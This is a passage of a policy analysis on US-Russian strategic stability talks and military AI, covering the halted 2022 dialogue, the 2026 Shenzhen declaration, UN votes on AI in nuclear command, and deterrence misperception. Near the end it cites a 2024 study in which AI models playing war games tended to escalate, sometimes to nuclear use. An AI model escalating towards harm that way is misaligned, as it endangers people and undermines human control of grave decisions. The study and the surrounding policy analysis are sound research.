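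Romashkina's proposal was about cyberattacks. It is relevant to AI because an enemy who can get into a command network might also corrupt the data that an AI system learns from, the danger Karasev had described in 2020. But a ban on such attacks would not limit what either government let its own software do. Romashkina was writing as an independent expert, so her paper is evidence of what some Russians hoped the talks would cover, not of what the delegations discussed.

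Her account of cybersecurity shows how a new subject gets onto an agenda. The Russian Security Council and the US National Security Council held separate consultations on it, and by her count there had already been five, including intermediate ones. Washington wanted to talk about ransomware gangs, while Moscow also wanted to discuss attacks on military command systems. The Russian Foreign Ministry still thought it premature to speak of binding agreements. AI had neither a separate channel nor a public dispute of this kind.

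### January 2022 and the halt

The governments had planned a third plenary meeting for early 2022, but Russia turned to security guarantees instead. On 15 December 2021 Ryabkov gave the Americans two draft agreements, one with the United States and one with NATO. Among other things, Moscow wanted Washington to keep medium-range missiles where they could not reach Russian territory and to withdraw its nuclear weapons from Europe.

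Sherman and Ryabkov met in Geneva on 10 January 2022, in what Washington called an extraordinary session of the Strategic Stability Dialogue. Sherman said afterwards that the United States was willing to discuss missiles in Europe and limits on military exercises. Ryabkov insisted on a guarantee that NATO would not expand further. His demand reflected the political part of the broad concept, which Putin and Xi had written down in 2016, and it now took priority over the working groups' technical questions. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, the United States halted the dialogue before either working group had published a result.

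American officials said AI came up at an introductory meeting, and they may have raised it themselves. The second working group could have pursued it, but the two sides had not begun to negotiate on AI when the war started, and neither is known to have proposed anything.

### From the halt to October 2026

The United States discussed nuclear AI with China instead. The South China Morning Post (2026), in a report that the Russian site InoSMI translated, says that Biden and Xi Jinping were close to an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons in 2023, but it collapsed at the last moment. They discussed the subject again in Peru in 2024, and each government issued its own statement.

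In 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, said publicly that the United States had a "clear and strong commitment" to human control over nuclear weapons decisions. He said that Britain and France had made similar commitments and that Washington would welcome the same from China and Russia, OODA Loop reported. By November 2026 Moscow had still not openly supported the principle, according to the *Post*.

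Meanwhile, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty never dealt with AI, but it provided a standing commission where American and Russian officials met to discuss practical problems. The commission lapsed along with the limits.

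On 23 June 2026, Ryabkov told the Primakov Readings, a foreign-policy conference, that Moscow had noticed "certain signals" that Washington was willing to discuss some aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. He said that no dialogue existed, however, and that a productive one would need visible shifts in American policy towards Russia. "There are no such shifts", he added, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian government's newspaper. He also repeated that any talks on strategic stability would have to include Britain and France.

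The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that on 20 October he said Russia was sending the United States all the necessary signals and that Washington knew its position well. The business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported the same day that Moscow saw no preconditions for resuming the bilateral dialogue. Ryabkov's condition in June concerned American policy as a whole, so it would have applied to talks on AI as much as to talks on warheads.

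### The Shenzhen summit

Prospects briefly looked better three weeks later, when the *South China Morning Post* reported on 11 November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that China, Russia and the United States might commit to controlling AI in their nuclear arsenals. Their officials had spent several weeks preparing for a meeting of the three presidents in Shenzhen. They had mostly set aside the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons, and were looking for subjects on which they could agree. One source called AI in nuclear command a safe, well-worn topic on which an agreement would be easy and would fit existing policy.

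The newspaper judged Moscow warier than Beijing of formal limits on AI in nuclear command, and unwilling to accept obligations that would restrict its armed forces. Heather Williams, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought some understanding on human control was possible, but she expected a missile launch notification agreement to be the easiest substantive result to achieve.

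The story spread quickly. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) summarised it in English, and Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) did so in Russian. InoSMI ran its translation under a headline about a "historic treaty", which went well beyond the text. All three rely on the same report and its unnamed sources, so they do not confirm one another.

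Xi, Putin and Donald Trump met on 19 November and issued a declaration with four numbered points. The text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the last point, the three presidents repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev formula and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They also committed themselves to "maintaining strategic stability" but again did not define it, and the declaration does not mention AI.

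Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the three leaders set no time frame for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin acknowledged at his press conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would stay in touch at the working level.

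The newspaper's report could still be accurate even though the declaration omits AI, since officials can discuss a commitment for weeks and then fail to agree on it. They may also have left AI for the promised dialogue, which is broad enough to include it. Nobody has publicly explained the omission. The three governments agreed to something close to what Biden and Putin had agreed in Geneva five years earlier, except that the 2021 statement named a specific forum and said it would open in the near future.

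### Why AI went missing

Washington halted the whole dialogue in 2022, including AI, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The war explains less well why the presidents published nothing on AI at their November 2026 summit, since they were meeting in person and officials had largely taken Ukraine off the agenda.

American policy may have played a part. Washington had long resisted negotiating over missile defence, which Moscow wanted included in any bargain, so Russia had little to gain from discussing only the subjects that interested the Americans. But Dean's appeal in 2024 shows the United States wanted a Russian commitment on nuclear AI. The emphasis changed under Trump. Before Shenzhen he spoke mainly of nuclear disarmament, and afterwards he said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Reuters reported no similar remark about Putin. Washington may now see AI as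 an issue to settle with China, its main competitor in the technology, though one remark is weak evidence for that.

China refuses three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said before the summit that China opposed putting disarmament on the agenda. This is good evidence of China's position on warheads but poor evidence of its position on AI, on which it had already issued a statement in 2024. China's opposition also has no bearing on what Russia and the United States could have discussed without it. Peskov said on 17 November that arms control was a matter for those two countries.

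Russian linkage, the practice of making talks on one subject depend on concessions elsewhere, has the most direct support for 2026, because Ryabkov stated the conditions himself. Linkage also fits the *Post*'s judgement that Moscow is the warier party on nuclear AI. However, Ryabkov's reported conditions concern strategic stability in general, so applying them to AI is an inference. And if the newspaper's sources were right, Russian officials discussed AI in nuclear command that autumn, before any of the shifts he had asked for.

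He returned to the subject in St Petersburg on 20 November, the day after the summit. He told reporters that the leaders' meeting might become "a certain starting point", but that there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three countries (RIA Novosti carried the fuller quotations). Kommersant reported that he wanted a wider agenda because new kinds of weapons were appearing and he thought it would be "imprudent" to reduce security to nuclear weapons alone. The only promise about weapons in the declaration his president had agreed to on 19 November concerned nuclear weapons.

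## Does the broad concept help or hinder limits on military AI?

Research on AI supports Ryabkov's objection to reducing security to nuclear weapons alone more than Russia's own diplomacy does. Researchers at SIPRI have concluded that military AI can raise the risk of nuclear war even when it has no nuclear role, which is roughly what one would expect from the broad concept of strategic stability. But a senior Russian diplomat did not apply the concept to military AI in two recent UN speeches on the subject. He argued that existing law was enough, and in 2025 Russia voted against a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command.

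### AI outside nuclear systems

In SIPRI's June 2025 paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer use the narrow sense of strategic stability and ask how AI in conventional forces might give a government a reason to strike first.

It might do so by shortening the time for decisions, as Kozyulin warned. SIPRI thinks this matters most for Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes of a warning. China and India usually store their warheads apart from the launchers, so their leaders would have more time to discover a mistake.

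AI can also bias decision-makers. Officers tend to accept a decision-support system's output, and the more opaque the system, the harder its output is to challenge. SIPRI expects such software to do well at problems governed by physics, such as predicting where a missile will land, and badly at predicting an enemy's intentions. In a conventional war, a headquarters might therefore receive a confident but baseless forecast that the other side is about to escalate, and pass it up to the leaders who control nuclear weapons.

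The remaining danger, which Kozyulin and Stefanovich had also described, is that AI will help conventional weapons find and destroy second-strike forces. Nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire both kinds of missile. A cyberattack meant to blind an enemy's conventional forces could therefore look like preparation for a nuclear strike. SIPRI attributes several Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar to AI-enabled drones, whereas Stefanovich had described such attacks without mentioning AI.

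The retaliation formula shows roughly how better targeting could weaken retaliation. In the earlier example of a force of 1,000 warheads facing 100 interceptions, a survival rate of 15% lets the country launch 150 warheads, of which 50 arrive. If AI-aided search for mobile launchers cut survival to 12%, the country would launch 120 and 20 would arrive. The attacker would have destroyed only 30 more warheads, but retaliation would have fallen by 60%.

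| Illustrative case | Survival before and after AI-aided search | Arriving before | Arriving after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened force, 100 interceptions | 15% → 12% | 50 | 20 |
| Weakened force, no missile defence | 15% → 12% | 150 | 120 |
| Starting force, 100 interceptions | 30% → 24% | 200 | 140 |

The search reduces survival by a fifth in every row. It does the most harm where other weapons have already destroyed most of the force and missile defence can intercept much of what is left. Russia argues for counting everything together for this reason, and AI fits that argument well. But the fall from 50 to 20 assumes that an attacker could already destroy 85% of the arsenal, which is doubtful in Russia's case.

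Finding mobile launchers is hard for two reasons. They move, so a sighting soon goes out of date. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be 20 km away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight time arrives, so the attacker has to follow it continuously or find it again. Launchers are also rare among the things that resemble them. If there were 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles of similar size, software that classified 99% of each correctly would pick out 99 launchers and about 1,000 other vehicles. An attacker who fired at every target would fire about ten missiles at other vehicles for each one that hit a launcher.

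A supporter of the Russian view can reply that the attacker would check each suspected target with a second sensor. If that sensor is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, the 1,000 false targets shrink to about ten, while 98 of the launchers stay on the list. AI is good at combining sensor data in this way. But the sensors' mistakes may be related, because a good decoy may fool both, and the country hiding the launchers can build more decoys once it suspects a search.

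SIPRI doubts that AI would let an attacker disarm a state with a large arsenal. The attacker would still need a great deal of firepower to destroy silos, submarines and scattered bases, and key parts of the retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states will probably survive in the near term. India, Pakistan and North Korea have more to fear because their forces are smaller and less varied. China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a response to American conventional capabilities. Pakistan and China therefore have a stronger case than Russia for a broad concept of strategic stability. Even so, a state might fire early if it merely suspected that AI had helped an adversary find its nuclear forces.

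The Western objection that a list of every relevant factor can never be complete also applies to AI. It is strong against the Russian concept as Moscow states it, but much weaker against SIPRI's selection of factors. Chernavskikh and Palayer concentrate on decision-support systems and on autonomy in conventional weapons that could attack nuclear forces. Their evidence supports the military part of the broad concept, but not the political conditions that Putin and Xi added in 2016.

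### A separate rule on nuclear decisions

The most obvious narrow agreement would be a rule that humans decide on nuclear use. In a July 2022 working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, Britain and the United States jointly pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. The Western pledge is broader, since "informing" a decision includes warning and intelligence. By SIPRI's count, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep humans in control of such decisions.

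Russia has accepted a similar limit for weapons in general. In October 2025, the Foreign Ministry's Konstantin Vorontsov called human control over weapons with AI "an important limitation". But he also said that each state should choose its own forms of control and that direct control should not be the only option (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He did not mention nuclear weapons.

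Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that Russia should use AI to analyse the situation when deciding on strategic nuclear forces, but that officials should keep the final say. She finds that Russian military and political circles apparently agree that humans should retain full control, although specialists still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and nuclear command.

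If that is right, Moscow could make the pledge without changing its policy, which is the best argument for treating the rule separately. Biden and Xi agreed on it without agreeing on anything about warheads or missile defence. Accepting the rule would not change any term in the retaliation formula, so it would not reduce the number of warheads Russia could retaliate with.

Moscow could object that the rule would leave American AI free to search for Russian launchers while Washington took credit for restraint, which is close to Stefanovich's charge of cynicism. SIPRI supplies a better version of the objection. It sees the danger of decision-support systems less in the removal of humans than in the loss of the conditions they need to exercise judgement, and the rule does nothing to protect those conditions. A strict version of the rule might also affect Perimeter, the system meant to secure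 retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. A government that fears such an attack will not want to discuss how Perimeter works.

These reasons support seeking more than a promise that no machine will order a nuclear launch, but they don't justify refusing that promise. It removes one way a nuclear war could start, and a government that has made it can still ask for limits on AI-aided targeting. Its main weakness is that inspectors cannot verify what software a rival has installed in a command bunker, so its value would depend on how much the governments that made it trust each other.

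### How Russia and the United States voted

The UN has voted on two resolutions on military AI. The first covers military AI in general, and in it the General Assembly encourages states to address the risks and opportunities. The second concerns AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Drafts go to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

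| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | Against | For |
| Military AI, First Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, First Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, full Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against |

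In 2024 only North Korea joined Russia in opposing the resolution on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later the United States switched to opposing it, and Israel and Burundi also voted against it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

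Vorontsov had explained Russia's view ten days before that vote. He saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks whatever the weapon. He added that AI weapons could be more accurate than human operators and so do less harm to civilians, and that states had still not agreed on a definition of the technology. He also objected to summits outside the UN, where a few countries write standards and offer them to everyone else for approval. He preferred the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus.

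Requiring consensus lets each of the main developers of these weapons block the rules, though there is a serious argument for it, since rules those developers reject will not restrain them. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records the kind of majority campaigners can win in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Vorontsov had said he expected the expert group to produce substantive results by the end of 2026, but that November, governments negotiating on autonomous weapons agreed only to hold more talks. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

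Vorontsov's reasons do not explain the vote on nuclear command. Humanitarian law governs how armies fight and gives little guidance to a crew that must decide whether a warning is false. The operative text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), begins with "Demands" and covers human control and oversight of whole command systems, including those that use AI. A government that wants to choose its own forms of control would dislike both the verb and the scope.

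Russia was one of nine states that voted against the resolution in December. The others included the United States, Britain and France, according to the United Nations, although those three had already promised human control. They may have been unwilling to let the Assembly demand what they had offered voluntarily. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, adds that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it abstained, a year after Xi had affirmed the principle of human control with Biden.

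In June 2026, UN members met in Geneva for their first exchange devoted to military AI. The United States did not attend, and Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to binding measures, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). On 25 November, the United Nations Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on AI governance that left out military uses, by 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union objected to the draft and 47 states abstained, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

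On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned of the risks of AI in nuclear command and called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the meeting, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story published by 95.5 WSB. Two weeks earlier, three of the nine had left AI out of the Shenzhen declaration.

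These votes are hard to attribute to the broad concept. The United States does not share it and voted the same way in 2025. Vorontsov also did not rely on the concept when he again rejected any new limits on weapons with AI, in a speech to the United Nations Disarmament Commission in April 2026. He did rely on it later in the speech, when he said that military build-ups in orbit threatened strategic stability, criticised the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome, and called for a legally binding treaty.

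A Russian diplomat could defend the difference by saying that a treaty can ban an object in orbit, while states have yet to define military AI. That argument is reasonable for targeting software but not for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which governments can define quite easily. A simpler explanation is that Russia wants binding limits where it fears American plans and freedom where it hopes to catch up. Washington likewise prefers freedom in a field it wants to dominate. The broad concept does more damage in the bilateral talks, where Ryabkov has made any dialogue on strategic stability depend on changes in American policy as a whole.

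### Do different ideas of deterrence make AI more dangerous?

Luba Zatsepina, who teaches international relations in Liverpool, argues that the governments could misread each other even if they agreed on human control. They mean different things by deterrence, she says, and would build those meanings into their software.

Zatsepina starts from the American theorist Kenneth Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons made states cautious because each could easily calculate what the other could do to it. She doubts that this holds once leaders depend on fast, opaque systems. She is mainly concerned with inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but fails to foresee that the other will see the action as a step towards war. This can happen even when the software works as its designers intended, because it can still misinterpret the enemy.

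She uses Russia as her example because its idea of deterrence differs from the Western one. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". To deter in English is to threaten a response, while the Russian term also suggests acting early to keep an opponent in check, by military or non-military means. Russian doctrine, in the 2024 Basic Principles, also provides for keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation. Russian military thinkers also write about "reflexive control", which means shaping what opponents perceive so that they choose what Russia wants.

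This could go wrong in a crisis. Suppose Russia moves some missile launchers out of their bases to deter NATO. An American system, designed on the assumption that such moves precede an attack, rates a strike as likely, and commanders raise the alert level. A Russian system classifies the higher alert as preparation for counterforce and recommends moving more launchers. Humans approve every step, using a machine's assessment to justify each decision.

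The first half of the argument, that the two sides think differently and often misunderstand each other, has good support. Zatsepina draws on Russian doctrine and on specialists who have studied it for years. She cites Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, who found that Western analysts were wrong to think Russia's strategy rests on a plan to exploit its advantage in low-yield nuclear weapons. She also quotes Matthew Kroenig, who sees Russia as a revisionist power that considers limited nuclear use a viable way to coerce NATO. If Western experts disagree this much about Russian intentions, it is unclear which view an engineer should put into a warning system.

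The second half of Zatsepina's argument, that AI makes the misunderstanding worse, rests mostly on reasoning. She calls her analysis conceptual and makes no empirical claim about how Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making. Her main experimental evidence is a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which AI models playing war games tended to escalate, in some cases as far as nuclear use. She notes that such experiments are limited and stylised. They also don't test her claim. To do that, researchers would have to compare pairs of systems built on the same idea of deterrence with pairs built on different ones. If both kinds of pair escalated equally, the escalation would come from the models themselves, and the difference in doctrine would matter little.

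AI might even narrow the gap. Zatsepina discusses a proposal by Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler to use it to explore more scenarios and help leaders understand an adversary's motives and red lines. For example, an analyst could use a model trained on Russian doctrine to test the assumption that Russians think like Americans. Zatsepina replies that such stabilising uses need transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which seldom exist. That is true of systems that two governments would run together, but it is less convincing for a tool that one government uses to question its own analysts, because this requires no trust from the other side. Secrecy about past nuclear crises would still leave gaps in the tool's training data.

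Her recommendations make sense even if AI adds little to the danger. She wants the nuclear powers to explain their ideas of deterrence to one another and to agree on transparency and confidence-building measures. Russia's broad concept would be a suitable topic for those talks, provided Moscow did not insist on settling every issue it covers first.
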